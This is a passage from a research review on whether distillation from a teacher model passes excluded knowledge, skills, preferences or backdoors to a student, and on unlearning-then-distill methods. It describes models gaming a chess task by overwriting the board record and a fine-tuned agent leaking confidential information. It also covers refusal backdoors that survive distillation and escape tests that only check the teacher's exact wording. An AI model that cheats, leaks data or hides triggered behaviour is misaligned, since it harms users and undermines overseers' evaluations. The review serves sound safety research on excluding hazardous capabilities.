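When the BERT students learned only from their teachers, nearly all of the drop in correct answers occurred with the first student. It answered 41 fewer questions correctly than the contaminated teacher, and the fifth student answered only five fewer than the first. One likely reason is that each round used the same kind of medical questions. The first student learned the part of the teacher's knowledge that those questions exposed, and a later student of the same design could learn it again from similar questions.

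Mixing in the published medical answers made the knowledge fade. With α = 0.6, BERT's score fell by 33 questions between the first round and the fifth. Each student kept about 89% of its teacher's advantage over the 25.76% baseline, and at that rate the advantage would halve about every six rounds. GPT-2 lost six questions over the five rounds at α = 1 and ten at α = 0.6, a difference too small to interpret from single runs.

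Repeated distillation therefore does not guarantee that excluded knowledge will disappear, even when no later model sees the original material. It is uncertain how far this applies to successive commercial models, because this experiment kept the model's design fixed and drew every round's questions from the same source. A developer would normally change the training data, and often the design, between generations.

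### When the effect is small

In *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) reply directly to *Data Laundering* with a much more reassuring conclusion, that distillation usually removes most of the leaked knowledge and could even be used to clean a contaminated model. On eight classification benchmarks, they compared the gain from training a model on the test data with the gain from distilling a contaminated teacher into a clean student. The gain through distillation was consistently smaller, and statistically insignificant in all but two cases.

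The exceptions matter more for excluded capabilities than the average does. Luo and colleagues found that the effect arose mainly when the training data differed substantially from the test data. On two benchmarks where the effect had been negligible, it became more significant as they made the training data less similar to the test data. A developer who filters a subject out of a student's data deliberately creates a wide gap between that data and tests of the subject, so exclusion may resemble the exceptions.

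This finding could be compatible with the stronger transfer through medical questions, which resemble GPQA more than reading questions do. Distillation material that resembles the test may reveal more of the teacher's knowledge, while a student whose own data already covers the test has little left to gain from the teacher. The benchmarks also test different abilities. A student can learn to sort news stories by topic from examples, but it can't learn the answer to a chemistry question from unrelated examples.

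### Test answers passed on through generated text

Every distilled student in *Data Laundering* learned from a teacher's soft labels, so the results may not hold for students trained on a teacher's text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared soft-label and text distillation on the same material.

They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a larger Gemma model, which they call Gemma-4B, on 448 GPQA questions, including all 198 in the Diamond set. Each teacher then produced 3,000 number sequences and 3,000 answers to everyday questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. This material contained no GPQA questions or answers. Some students trained on the text, and others trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position in that text. Each teacher had one student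 of the same size and one smaller student.

The test listed the answer options in a different order than the teacher's training did, so a model could not score well by remembering the letter of each answer. The teachers scored 56.57% and 64.65% on the Diamond questions. The four students' average score rose from 26.25% to 29.42% after training on the text of number sequences, and to 31.06% after training on the Dolly answers in either form. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the test passes through all four combinations of material and labels. However, Gemma-4B's score fell by half a point when it learned from probabilities on number sequences.

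A student might improve slightly after any further training, whichever teacher it learns from. To check this, Mansurov and colleagues repeated the experiment with an unmodified Qwen3 model as the teacher, though only for the smallest student (0.6 billion parameters). The table compares this clean teacher with the one trained on the benchmark, and includes ARC-Challenge, a science test they used in the same way.

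| Test | Material | Labels | Student before (%) | After clean teacher (%) | After benchmark teacher (%) | Difference between teachers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Numbers | Hard | 26.26 | 28.28 | 29.80 | 1.52 |
| GPQA | Numbers | Soft | 26.26 | 28.28 | 29.29 | 1.01 |
| GPQA | Dolly | Hard | 26.26 | 26.26 | 31.31 | 5.05 |
| GPQA | Dolly | Soft | 26.26 | 25.76 | 29.80 | 4.04 |
| ARC | Numbers | Hard | 50.00 | 47.44 | 56.31 | 8.87 |
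| ARC | Numbers | Soft | 50.00 | 51.96 | 55.46 | 3.50 |
| ARC | Dolly | Hard | 50.00 | 49.23 | 57.25 | 8.02 |
| ARC | Dolly | Soft | 50.00 | 48.98 | 56.66 | 7.68 |

The GPQA evidence for the claim about number sequences is weak. More than half of the student's gain from number text also appeared with the clean teacher. The remaining 1.52 points are three questions out of 198, and a score of about 28% on that many questions has a standard error of roughly 3.2 points. Each result comes from a single run, so a different random seed could easily reverse the order. The Dolly answers gave larger differences of ten questions with hard labels and eight with soft labels. These differences suggest an effect of leaked answers, but repeated runs would be needed to establish it. If taken at face value, the ten questions correspond to a fraction transferred of about 17%, far below the 69% for BERT.

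The experiment also has less control over what the student already knew. Qwen3 and the Gemma models came out after GPQA, so their developers may have trained them on some of its questions. Scores close to chance suggest the student could not use any such knowledge, but they do not prove it had none.

The ARC differences are larger, and the test has about six times as many questions, so chance is a less likely explanation. The ARC teacher trained on 1,119 questions from the training set and never saw the test questions, so the differences are not evidence of leaked answers. Anything the teacher passed on must have been general knowledge of the subject or skill at this kind of test.

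A comparison of the teachers suggests that the student gained more from skill at the test than from science knowledge. The untouched Qwen3 teacher scored 73.72% on ARC, almost 24 points above the student, yet distilling from it raised the student's score by at most two points. Fine-tuning on ARC improved the teacher by just 6.91 points, but its student then scored up to 8.87 points higher than the untouched teacher's student. If number sequences had been transmitting science knowledge, the untouched teacher should have passed on much of it. The student may instead have picked up a habit from the teacher's fine-tuning, such as how to choose a single letter as an answer. A teacher fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about another subject would have helped separate the two explanations, for GPQA as well as for ARC.

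### Hidden refusals

*Selective Transfer* compares test answers with a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained the trigger and to answer normally otherwise. The four triggers were the invented word "BadMagic", two five-digit numbers, and the common words "name", "difference" and "many" scattered through the prompt. The teachers refused between 98.5% and 100% of prompts with a trigger.

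Students that trained on the teachers' text did not acquire the backdoor. Averaged over all four triggers and both kinds of material, they refused 1.72% of prompts with a trigger, compared with 2.19% for the untouched models. Students that trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.47%. The common-word trigger had the strongest effect. With the Dolly material, it raised the refusal rate to 85.5% for Gemma-4B and 69.0% for the larger Qwen3 student, though none of the students' training examples showed a refusal in response to the trigger.

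Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by how widely each property changes the teacher's outputs. They say that training on a benchmark changes the outputs in many places, so traces of it appear in unrelated text. A backdoor leaves the outputs almost unchanged when the trigger is absent, so ordinary text gives the student little to learn from. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that benchmark training leaves traces in unrelated text is weak, because when GPQA answers pass through number text, the gain over the clean-teacher comparison is only three questions.

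With soft labels, the backdoor passed more easily than the test answers. Gemma-4B acquired about 85% of its teacher's extra refusals from the Dolly probabilities, but only about 19% of its teacher's advantage on GPQA. This may be because a backdoor is a single rule, while the GPQA teacher had to learn hundreds of separate answers. If so, a student could acquire one dangerous behavior almost completely while missing most of a large body of knowledge.

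A student's exposure to the trigger during distillation also affects whether it shows the backdoor. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) varied the share of distillation examples that contained a trigger. With no triggers, Qwen students showed the backdoor in at most 2.4% of tests. With triggers in 5% of the examples, the rate was 95.0% for a trigger at the end of the prompt and 96.0% for a trigger phrase, but only 16.1% for a trigger at a random position. By analogy, a small share of distillation prompts on an excluded subject might be enough to draw out a teacher's knowledge of it. A developer could reduce that risk by filtering the prompts as well as the teacher's answers.

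The near-zero results without triggers are hard to reconcile with one result from *Selective Transfer*, in which Gemma-4B refused 41.5% of prompts containing "BadMagic" after learning from Dolly probabilities, although ordinary Dolly questions would not contain that word. Scoring may account for some of the difference. Mansurov and colleagues first counted only responses that repeated the teacher's exact refusal sentence, and every student scored zero. The higher figures come from using another language model to judge whether a response was a refusal in any wording. Many students had learned to refuse in their own words, and some explained that the trigger was a typing error. A test for a returned capability could similarly miss it by checking only for the form it took in the teacher.

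### Memorised passages

Another experiment seems to show that distillation keeps a teacher's private knowledge out of the student. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages of web text and used it to teach a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

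The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages and the student 0.07%. A model of the student's size that trained directly on the passages had memorised 0.17%. Most of what the student memorised was highly predictable text that the directly trained model had memorised too. Borkar and colleagues also found that the students reproduced only 18, or about 0.9%, of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the directly trained model had not.

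Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the soft labels. Direct training pushes a small model to give the exact next word a high probability, even in a passage that it cannot otherwise predict. A student that matches probabilities can remain uncertain about such a passage and so fail to reproduce it. The risk was somewhat greater with hard labels, where the student trains on the teacher's text. That student memorised no more passages overall, but it inherited 50 of those that only the teacher had memorised. A teacher that has memorised a passage writes it out word for word, so the student trains on the passage itself.

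These results do not test exclusion, because all three models trained on the same million passages. The student did not memorise most of them. *Data Laundering* tested whether the teacher could pass on answers to test questions the student never saw. A low rate of memorisation in the first experiment does not rule out a high rate of transfer in the second.

In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that the student had memorised from its distillation data, then trained a new student with the same teacher. The new student memorised only four passages, none of which the first student had memorised. Filtering the student's data therefore apparently kept out all 706 passages, even though the teacher had learned from the full set.

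This is a narrow case, however, because the measure is strict. A student that predicted each token correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get 50 tokens in a row right only about 8% of the time. It could have learned most of a passage and still count as having memorised nothing. Answering a GPQA question requires much less, since the student only has to rank the right answer above three others.

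## Experiments on skills passed through unrelated training data

A model that has learned the answers to a test may still be unable to work out new ones. Dangerous capabilities often require the skill of working out new answers as well as knowledge of facts. Most research on subliminal learning has studied preferences, usually for an animal, rather than skills or facts.

Cloud and colleagues devised the animal-preference experiment, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* repeats it with open models. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love wolves, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any continuation that contains more than numbers and separators. They then train a student, another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest without giving it the instruction. In one set of runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, students mentioned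 wolves in 50.4% of answers about their favourite animal, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

A preference is a poor test case for an excluded capability, because the student already knew about wolves and a one-sentence instruction would have given it the same preference. The signal can also be crude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that a student shifts towards cats largely regardless of whether its teacher loves or hates them. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the effect's strength varied with the animal, the model and the way the teacher generated its numbers. Unrelated data would hardly threaten exclusion if it could only make a model mention cats more often, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether it could also pass on a skill.

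### A function absent from pretraining

The experiment required a skill that the student could learn only from the teacher, so the task was to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The network has two hidden layers and only 420 parameters. It takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50 and returns four others. Because the weights are random, no book or website describes the function, and a student that can predict its outputs must have learned about it from the teacher.

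The teacher was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter language model, which trained five times over on 50,000 worked examples. Dubiński and colleagues scored it with

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the correct output, ŷ is the model's answer and ȳ is the average correct output. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. The teacher reached 0.92 on 3,000 new inputs. Before this training, only three of the model's 3,000 answers even had the right format.

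The teacher then extended 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 requests from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. A filter removed every prompt or answer that contained a digit or any word from the task's prompt. The student, another copy of the original Qwen model, learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. Dubiński and colleagues also deleted digits, number words and sign words such as "minus" from those probabilities, so the teacher could not pass on the function by making particular numbers more likely.

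The student scored 0.38. A linear fit, which predicts each output as a weighted sum of the four inputs, scored 0.27, so the student had learned something about the nonlinear part of the function. With a baseline of 0, the fraction transferred is about 41%.

A student trained on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities scored 0.00. It still gave four whole numbers in every answer, so it had learned the format from the text but not the function. Part of that format appeared in the training data, since the word lists also used commas.

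The score of 0.38 is the best of three results. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random networks, and neither student matched the linear fit.

| Random network | Linear fit (R²) | Student (R²) | Teacher (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The students averaged 0.28, almost the same as the linear fits. Some information about the function did pass to students 1 and 2, because any score clearly above 0 requires it. Both also beat the linear fit on one of the four outputs, where a weighted sum works badly. But a typical student learned only a rough approximation, even though each student went through its 260,000 examples 20 times, about 21 times as many training examples as the teacher needed to learn the function directly.

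### Strengthening an existing skill

Text worked much better when the student already had some of the skill. In the letter-counting task, a model reads 11 to 13 words and states how many times a given letter occurs. The correct answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so always giving the same answer would score about 9%. The original Qwen model scored 27.3%.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher on 39,600 counting examples and had it answer Alpaca instructions. They removed prompts and answers with words related to counting letters or spelling, which left 11,000 pairs. A student trained on this text scored 44.1%. A control student, trained with the same settings and random seed on the original model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%. Further training on Alpaca answers therefore does not explain the improvement.

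Both models in this run used LoRA adapters throughout the network. Dubiński and colleagues then restricted the adapters to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The teacher's score fell slightly, from 97.6% to 95.2%, but the student's rose from 44.1% to 59.8%. The fraction transferred doubled from 24% to the 48% calculated earlier. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not normally restrict adapters this way, so the 44.1% result is probably closer to what would happen in practice.

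The student had also learned more than the answers its teacher had practised. None of the teacher's training examples had a count above 10, yet the attention-only student gave the right answer for 11.1% of texts with counts from 11 to 15, compared with 0.1% for the original model.

These experiments suggest that strengthening a skill is easier than creating one, but they don't compare the two directly. Letter counting and the random function differ in difficulty, and the students received different amounts of data. A controlled test would use one task and vary how much of the skill the student had at the start.

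### Prompts and steering vectors

Blank and colleagues proposed that subliminal learning works by giving the student a steering vector. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such a vector or a written instruction could reproduce what their students had learned.

Prompting did not teach the model either skill. The best instruction for letter counting, to scan the text one character at a time, raised accuracy only to 29.8%. For the random function, even with 128 worked examples in the prompt, the model's average error was higher than if it had always given the average output.

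The steering vector came closer. Dubiński and colleagues added one vector of 2,048 numbers at a single layer, just before the model answered, and trained it directly on the task. On letter counting it reached 48.8%, better than the student with adapters throughout the network but worse than the attention-only student. It got every count above 10 wrong. The next table gives the R² scores for the random function on which the student scored 0.38.

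| Test inputs | Linear fit | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, as in training | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| The same numbers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Whole numbers written as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The vector matched the student on familiar inputs but did much worse on unfamiliar ones, which is evidence that the student had acquired more than a vector at one layer can supply. Vectors at several layers might do better, so a broader version of the steering account remains possible. The training also differed. The vector was trained on correct answers to whole-number inputs, while the student learned from a teacher that could already handle the other kinds of input fairly well.

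### A hidden rule and cheating at chess

Dubiński and colleagues also tested two behaviours that fall between a preference and a skill. They trained three teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names. Three students then learned from the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 number sequences. They answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name, ranging from 15.0% to 38.8% between students, and never for prompts with a male name or no name. The researchers had selected these sequences by keeping the half that was most characteristic of each teacher.

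Text alone could also pass on the rule, but it took 4.5 million number sequences. The student trained this way first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers was 17.0% at one point and 8.5% at the end of training. Mansurov and colleagues had found no backdoor in students trained on text, perhaps because they used too little of it. A short experiment that finds no transfer is therefore weak evidence that none would occur in a training run with thousands of times as much data.

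In the chess experiment, the model plays an engine it can beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat and trained three students on its probabilities for number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. Because the original model already cheated sometimes, the students had become more willing to use an ability they already had.

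### Transfer between different models

All these students began as copies of their teacher's base model. Dubiński and colleagues tried once to pass letter counting to a different model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, using text from the Qwen teacher. The student scored 9.5%, no better than the original Nemotron's 9.8%. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

The Nemotron student may have failed because it had a different base model, because it had no skill to strengthen, or both. Its failure is therefore not conclusive evidence that a skill cannot pass between unrelated models. Nemotron started at about the level of guessing, while Qwen started at 27.3%. Text had also failed to teach the random function to a Qwen student that knew nothing about it.

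Tang and colleagues made a much larger comparison, but it covered only preferences. They used the Pythia and OLMo families of language models, which include versions that differ in specific ways, such as their initial random weights or the order of their pretraining text. They had to pretrain some versions themselves after discovering that the released Pythia models shared the same initial weights, which were supposed to differ.

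Teachers with a favourite animal wrote number sequences, and students trained on these sequences as in the original experiment. Each pair of models also had control students, which trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher. Tang and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did for the same pair and animal. The table gives the share of runs that passed this test and the median rise in probability among those runs.

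| Models | What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Pretraining corpus only | 48% | 3.4 |
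| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, two sizes | Data order in some pairs | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | Neither weights nor architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out every run that failed the test. Among Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, 81% of 26,879 runs failed, so the typical effect was almost certainly smaller than 0.8 points. The effect is still real. Tang and colleagues saw 5,010 successful runs, whereas there would be a 95% chance of seeing no more than 586 if the teacher's preference made no difference. A rise of 0.8 points is also not negligible for a model that starts by giving the animal a probability of around 1% or less.

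A few runs produced far larger effects, up to 61.1 points between Pythia models that shared neither property. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after 20 passes through the data, but that much training also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The effect also varied by animal, with a median of 5.6 points for dogs and 0.4 for pigs among successful runs with these models.

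A preference can therefore pass from teacher to student even if they started pretraining from different random weights, though in Pythia sharing those weights helps. Using the same pretrained model for both makes a much larger difference. This fits the shared-start argument, which concerns the weights teacher and student have when fine-tuning begins, because two models that start pretraining with the same random weights may have very different weights by the end.

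In on-policy distillation with soft labels, however, preferences passed just as well between different 160-million-parameter Pythia models as within the same model. Across sizes and families, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's probabilities included direct evidence of its preference, because the teacher gave the word "bear" a higher probability even in unrelated text. Without animal names in the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, so the names probably accounted for most of the transfer between these two models.

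A student also apparently needs to have learned a fair amount before a teacher's probabilities on unrelated text can change what it prefers. With soft labels, a Pythia student taken from step 2,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost none of the preference from more mature teachers, but a teacher taken from the same step could still influence mature students.

Other kinds of data have carried traits between different models more strongly than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a teacher model with a biasing instruction to select pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from an existing collection. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but several different student models became more sycophantic or more misaligned after training on them than after training on random pairs.

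In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from another family, had written the records to include some harmful actions, such as slowing down another program. After this training, Llama leaked confidential information in 24.9% of trials of a test scenario, up from 4.6%. Deleting the harmful actions from the records before training lowered the leak rate only slightly, to 24.6%. Training Llama on records that Gemini had written as harmless from the start resulted in a rate of 15.5%.

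In these two studies, training again passed on a disposition. Llama could already leak a document, and training made it more likely to do so. Dixit's records are also closer to the tested behaviour than number lists are, because the records and the behaviour both involve an agent acting through tools.

### The dispute over adapters

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that a teacher's preference did not pass to students through unrelated data when training updated every weight, which is a reason to doubt that such transfer matters for ordinary training. LoRA instead trains a small adapter, whose rank sets how many independent directions of change it can make to each weight matrix. The effect grew with rank up to a point and then shrank. Students trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, against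 8.9% with no training. One interpretation is that a student with enough capacity can learn the patterns in the teacher's numbers directly, while a more constrained student takes a shortcut that also transfers the preference.

The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before a conversation. The rank-32 students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When tested without it, they mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers. If skills behave the same way, a developer could test a successor under one prompt and miss a capability that appears under another.

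Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern for their French-speaking backdoor. With rank-8 adapters in the attention layers, students answered in French after 23.5% of female names, but with rank-8 adapters throughout the network, the rate never exceeded 1.0%. With smaller rank-1 adapters throughout the network, the rate was 3.5%. The researchers suggest that this kind of transfer weakens as the number of trainable parameters grows.

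Tang and colleagues did transfer preferences without adapters, but the transfer worked with plain gradient descent and failed with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, at all eight learning rates they tried. The students that acquired a preference also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, and their error rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats. A rise of 1 nat means the model assigns the correct next token, on average, a little over a third of the probability it did before.

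They also cite two other studies that found transfer when training updated every weight. They say that Feng needed far more than 10,000 examples, and that Morgulis and Hewitt used an Adam optimiser with a teacher whose preference came from a steering vector. Overall, the evidence is against the claim that subliminal learning happens only with adapters, but adapters do seem to make it much easier to produce with the small datasets researchers use.

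Dubiński and colleagues trained an adapter in every case where they passed a skill to a student. A developer training a successor usually updates every weight instead, and uses far more data than any of these experiments did. Updating every weight should weaken the effect and the extra data should strengthen it, but nobody has measured the net result for a skill.

### Implications for hazardous knowledge

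None of these experiments passed on a body of factual knowledge. The random function was new to the students, but they learned it badly even though 420 numbers specify it completely. Expertise in virology involves thousands of facts that do not follow from one another, and the skill to apply them.

Preferences need far less information to transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at random, keeping only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. Pythia students still acquired between 40% and 92% of the original effect, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. A table of number frequencies can transmit a preference such as a fondness for dogs, but it can hold little of the information in a textbook.

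As a side check, Dixit measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Scores rose by similar amounts in most of the fine-tuned models, including one trained on an ordinary public collection of tool-use examples. The model trained on the harmful records was an outlier that Dixit could not explain. The check used only 100 samples and had no teacher with special knowledge to pass on, so it gives no real evidence that such knowledge was passed on through the data.

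The risk to a developer probably depends on how the capability was excluded. An unlearned model often still has the capability in its weights, which are nearly the same as those of the original model, where the capability shows openly. Using the original as a teacher for the unlearned model would resemble the letter-counting experiment, where ordinary text was enough to strengthen a skill. But the letter-counting student already showed some of its skill, and none of these experiments started with an unlearned student.

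A model whose developer filtered its pretraining data, by contrast, has little or no excluded capability to strengthen, and a teacher that learned the excluded subject during its own pretraining must be a different pretrained model. When teacher and student came from different pretrained models, preferences passed weakly through number text, and the one attempt to pass on a skill failed. The developer would lose this protection if it fine-tuned a copy of the filtered model on the excluded subject, perhaps to study the risk, and later used that copy as a teacher.

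## Experiments that distil an unlearned model into a fresh student

In the experiments on test answers and skills, the teacher had the relevant knowledge and could show it when prompted. Lee and colleagues instead used teachers that had never learned the excluded subject or had gone through unlearning. They measured how quickly the students relearned the subject and found that this depended mostly on each student's starting weights.

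### Two students with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues first set up a case in which unlearning Korean succeeds perfectly, judged by outputs alone. They trained a reference model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion tokens of Korean, and an oracle model of the same design on English only. They then trained two students to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on text that was half English and half Korean. One student started from the reference model's weights, and so could already model Korean, while the other started from random weights.

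By the end of training, the KL divergence from the oracle was close to zero for both students, so all three models would have scored about equally poorly on a test of Korean. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about eight million tokens of Korean over 500 steps, using ten learning rates and keeping the best result at each step, as a determined attacker would. The student that started with the reference model's weights relearned Korean quickly, while the student that started with random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared in 300-million-parameter models, where multiplication and division were excluded and addition and subtraction were kept.

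Many unlearning methods train a model's outputs, and an oracle's outputs are the best possible target. Training on this target still left Korean in the inherited weights. The match was an average over typical text, so the two students may have differed on unusual prompts or in very small probabilities, differences that an ordinary evaluation would probably miss.

This experiment cannot show whether a suppressed capability passes from teacher to student, because the oracle had no Korean ability to pass on. To test that, Lee and colleagues needed a teacher whose weights still contained the capability.

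### Teachers with a suppressed capability

They made such teachers by applying three unlearning methods to the reference models: the gradient difference method described earlier (GradDiff), maximum entropy (MaxEnt) and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). MaxEnt minimises

L = L_uniform + L_retain

where L_uniform is a KL divergence that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards giving every token the same probability. RMU works on internal activations. It pushes them in a random direction when the model reads text from the forget set and keeps them close to the original when it reads text from the retain set. The forget and retain sets together were less than 0.01% of the size of the pretraining data.

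MaxEnt raised the model's prediction error on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 nats, while its error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The models' Gemma tokenizer has about 256,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would have an error of ln 256,000, or about 12.45. The MaxEnt teacher's predictions on Korean therefore carried almost no information. GradDiff pushed the error on Korean above 30 at every learning rate, so the teacher gave the correct next token far less probability than a uniform guess would. RMU did more damage to English, raising the error to 5.46 even at the learning rate that harmed English least. At that rate, the error on Korean rose only to 7.27.

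Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a student of the same design with random weights, a procedure they call *Unlearn-and-Distill*. Each student trained on its teacher's probabilities, using the same data and number of steps as the original model. With all three unlearning methods, the students relearned Korean more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained only on English.

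The arithmetic results were similar, though weaker for RMU. Before unlearning, the model got 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems right and 86.8% of multiplication and division problems. MaxEnt reduced these scores to about 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning well. RMU reduced them to 62% and 6.8%, and its student relearned faster than the other students, though still more slowly than the RMU teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when unlearning makes a poor trade-off between removing one skill and keeping the other. A teacher that still solves some multiplication problems can pass some of that ability to its student.

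A teacher's visible behaviour matters more when the student is fresh, because a fresh student can learn only from the teacher's outputs on the distillation data. If those outputs contain little about the subject, the student has little to learn the capability from.

The teacher's outputs on English text could in principle have carried traces of its suppressed Korean. Behrens and Zdeborová showed that enough soft labels can determine a simple teacher's weights, and a student that recovered all of its teacher's weights would also have recovered the Korean. The students' slow relearning suggests that the soft labels in this experiment conveyed far too little information for that. But the models were weak. An error of 4.94 nats on English is equivalent to choosing among about 140 equally likely tokens at each step. With more capable models, the teacher's outputs might carry more traces of Korean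 and the student might learn more from them.

### Why the Korean text did not teach Korean

Half of the distillation text was Korean, so it contained a large amount of the excluded subject. Ordinary next-token training on the same text would have taught the students Korean, as it had taught the reference model. They did not learn it because their target at each position was the teacher's prediction instead of the actual next token. When the teacher's prediction is nearly uniform for all Korean text, the student learns to give a nearly uniform prediction too.

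With this design, the developer does not have to find and label every Korean document, because the unlearned teacher gives uninformative targets wherever it detects the subject. But Korean is unusually easy to detect because it has its own script, and multiplication problems have their own symbols and phrases. Dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary medicine. An unlearned model might give uninformative predictions on a passage that resembles its forget set but good predictions on a research paper about the same subject, and the student would then learn the subject from those.

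The result would probably change if the developer mixed in ordinary next-token training on the same text. Suppose the actual next token has weight λ in the loss and the teacher has weight 1 − λ. On average, the student then trains towards

(1 − λ) p_T + λq

where p_T is the teacher's prediction and q is the true distribution of next tokens in Korean text. With a uniform teacher and λ = 0.1, a token that should have a probability of 50% would get about 5%. The uniform part adds less than 0.000004 to each token, so it barely changes which tokens the student ranks highest. The student would have learned Korean and would show it at a tenth of the normal strength.

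The student's error on Korean would be about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, higher than that of a model that predicts Korean normally. Adding that to the reference model's 3.47 nats gives about 5.8, compared with 12.4 for the MaxEnt teacher. Text sampled from this student would be mostly random tokens, so an evaluator could easily conclude that it had not learned Korean. But anyone who subtracted the uniform part and rescaled the rest would have a working model of Korean. The capability would be suppressed, even though the student had started from random weights and had never learned from a teacher that showed it.

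Lee and colleagues did not run this variation, and the calculation assumes that the student has the capacity and training time to fit the mixed target. Still, the calculation suggests that random starting weights and a suppressed teacher are not enough to keep knowledge out of the student if other training material covers the subject. Mixing in ordinary training made the teacher's knowledge fade in *Data Laundering*, but here it would teach the student what the teacher suppresses. A developer who wanted a mixed loss would need to filter at least the text used for next-token training.

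All of these students learned from soft labels. Lee and colleagues did not test students trained on text written by the unlearned teacher, which would probably contain little Korean.

### Partly damaging the old weights

Unlearn-and-Distill needs few labels, but it requires about as many training steps as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, *Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs* (UNDO), which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them. The student starts from

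θ = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. The number α controls how much of the old weights disappears, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it is a fresh student. The undamaged unlearned model then serves as the teacher. Distillation stops once the student has regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained subject, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

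To measure how much this helps, Lee and colleagues compared three models after the same relearning attack:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Each P is a model's performance on the excluded subject. For example, if the attack brought the error on Korean down to 4 for the unlearned model, 5 for the UNDO model and 6 for a model trained on filtered data, the robustness would be 50%.

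More damage made the models more robust but increased the compute needed for distillation. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and α = 0.2 already had a noticeable effect. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. At α = 0.6, the students needed about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic.

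The 60–80% figure is the number of training steps as a share of those used for the filtered model. Each distillation step also requires running the teacher. By a common rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much compute as running the model, so a teacher of the same size adds a third to the compute unless the developer has stored its probabilities. This would raise 60–80% to roughly 80–107%. UNDO also needs a trained model to start from. Its clearest advantage is that it needs less labelling, because perfect filtering would require the developer to label the whole corpus.

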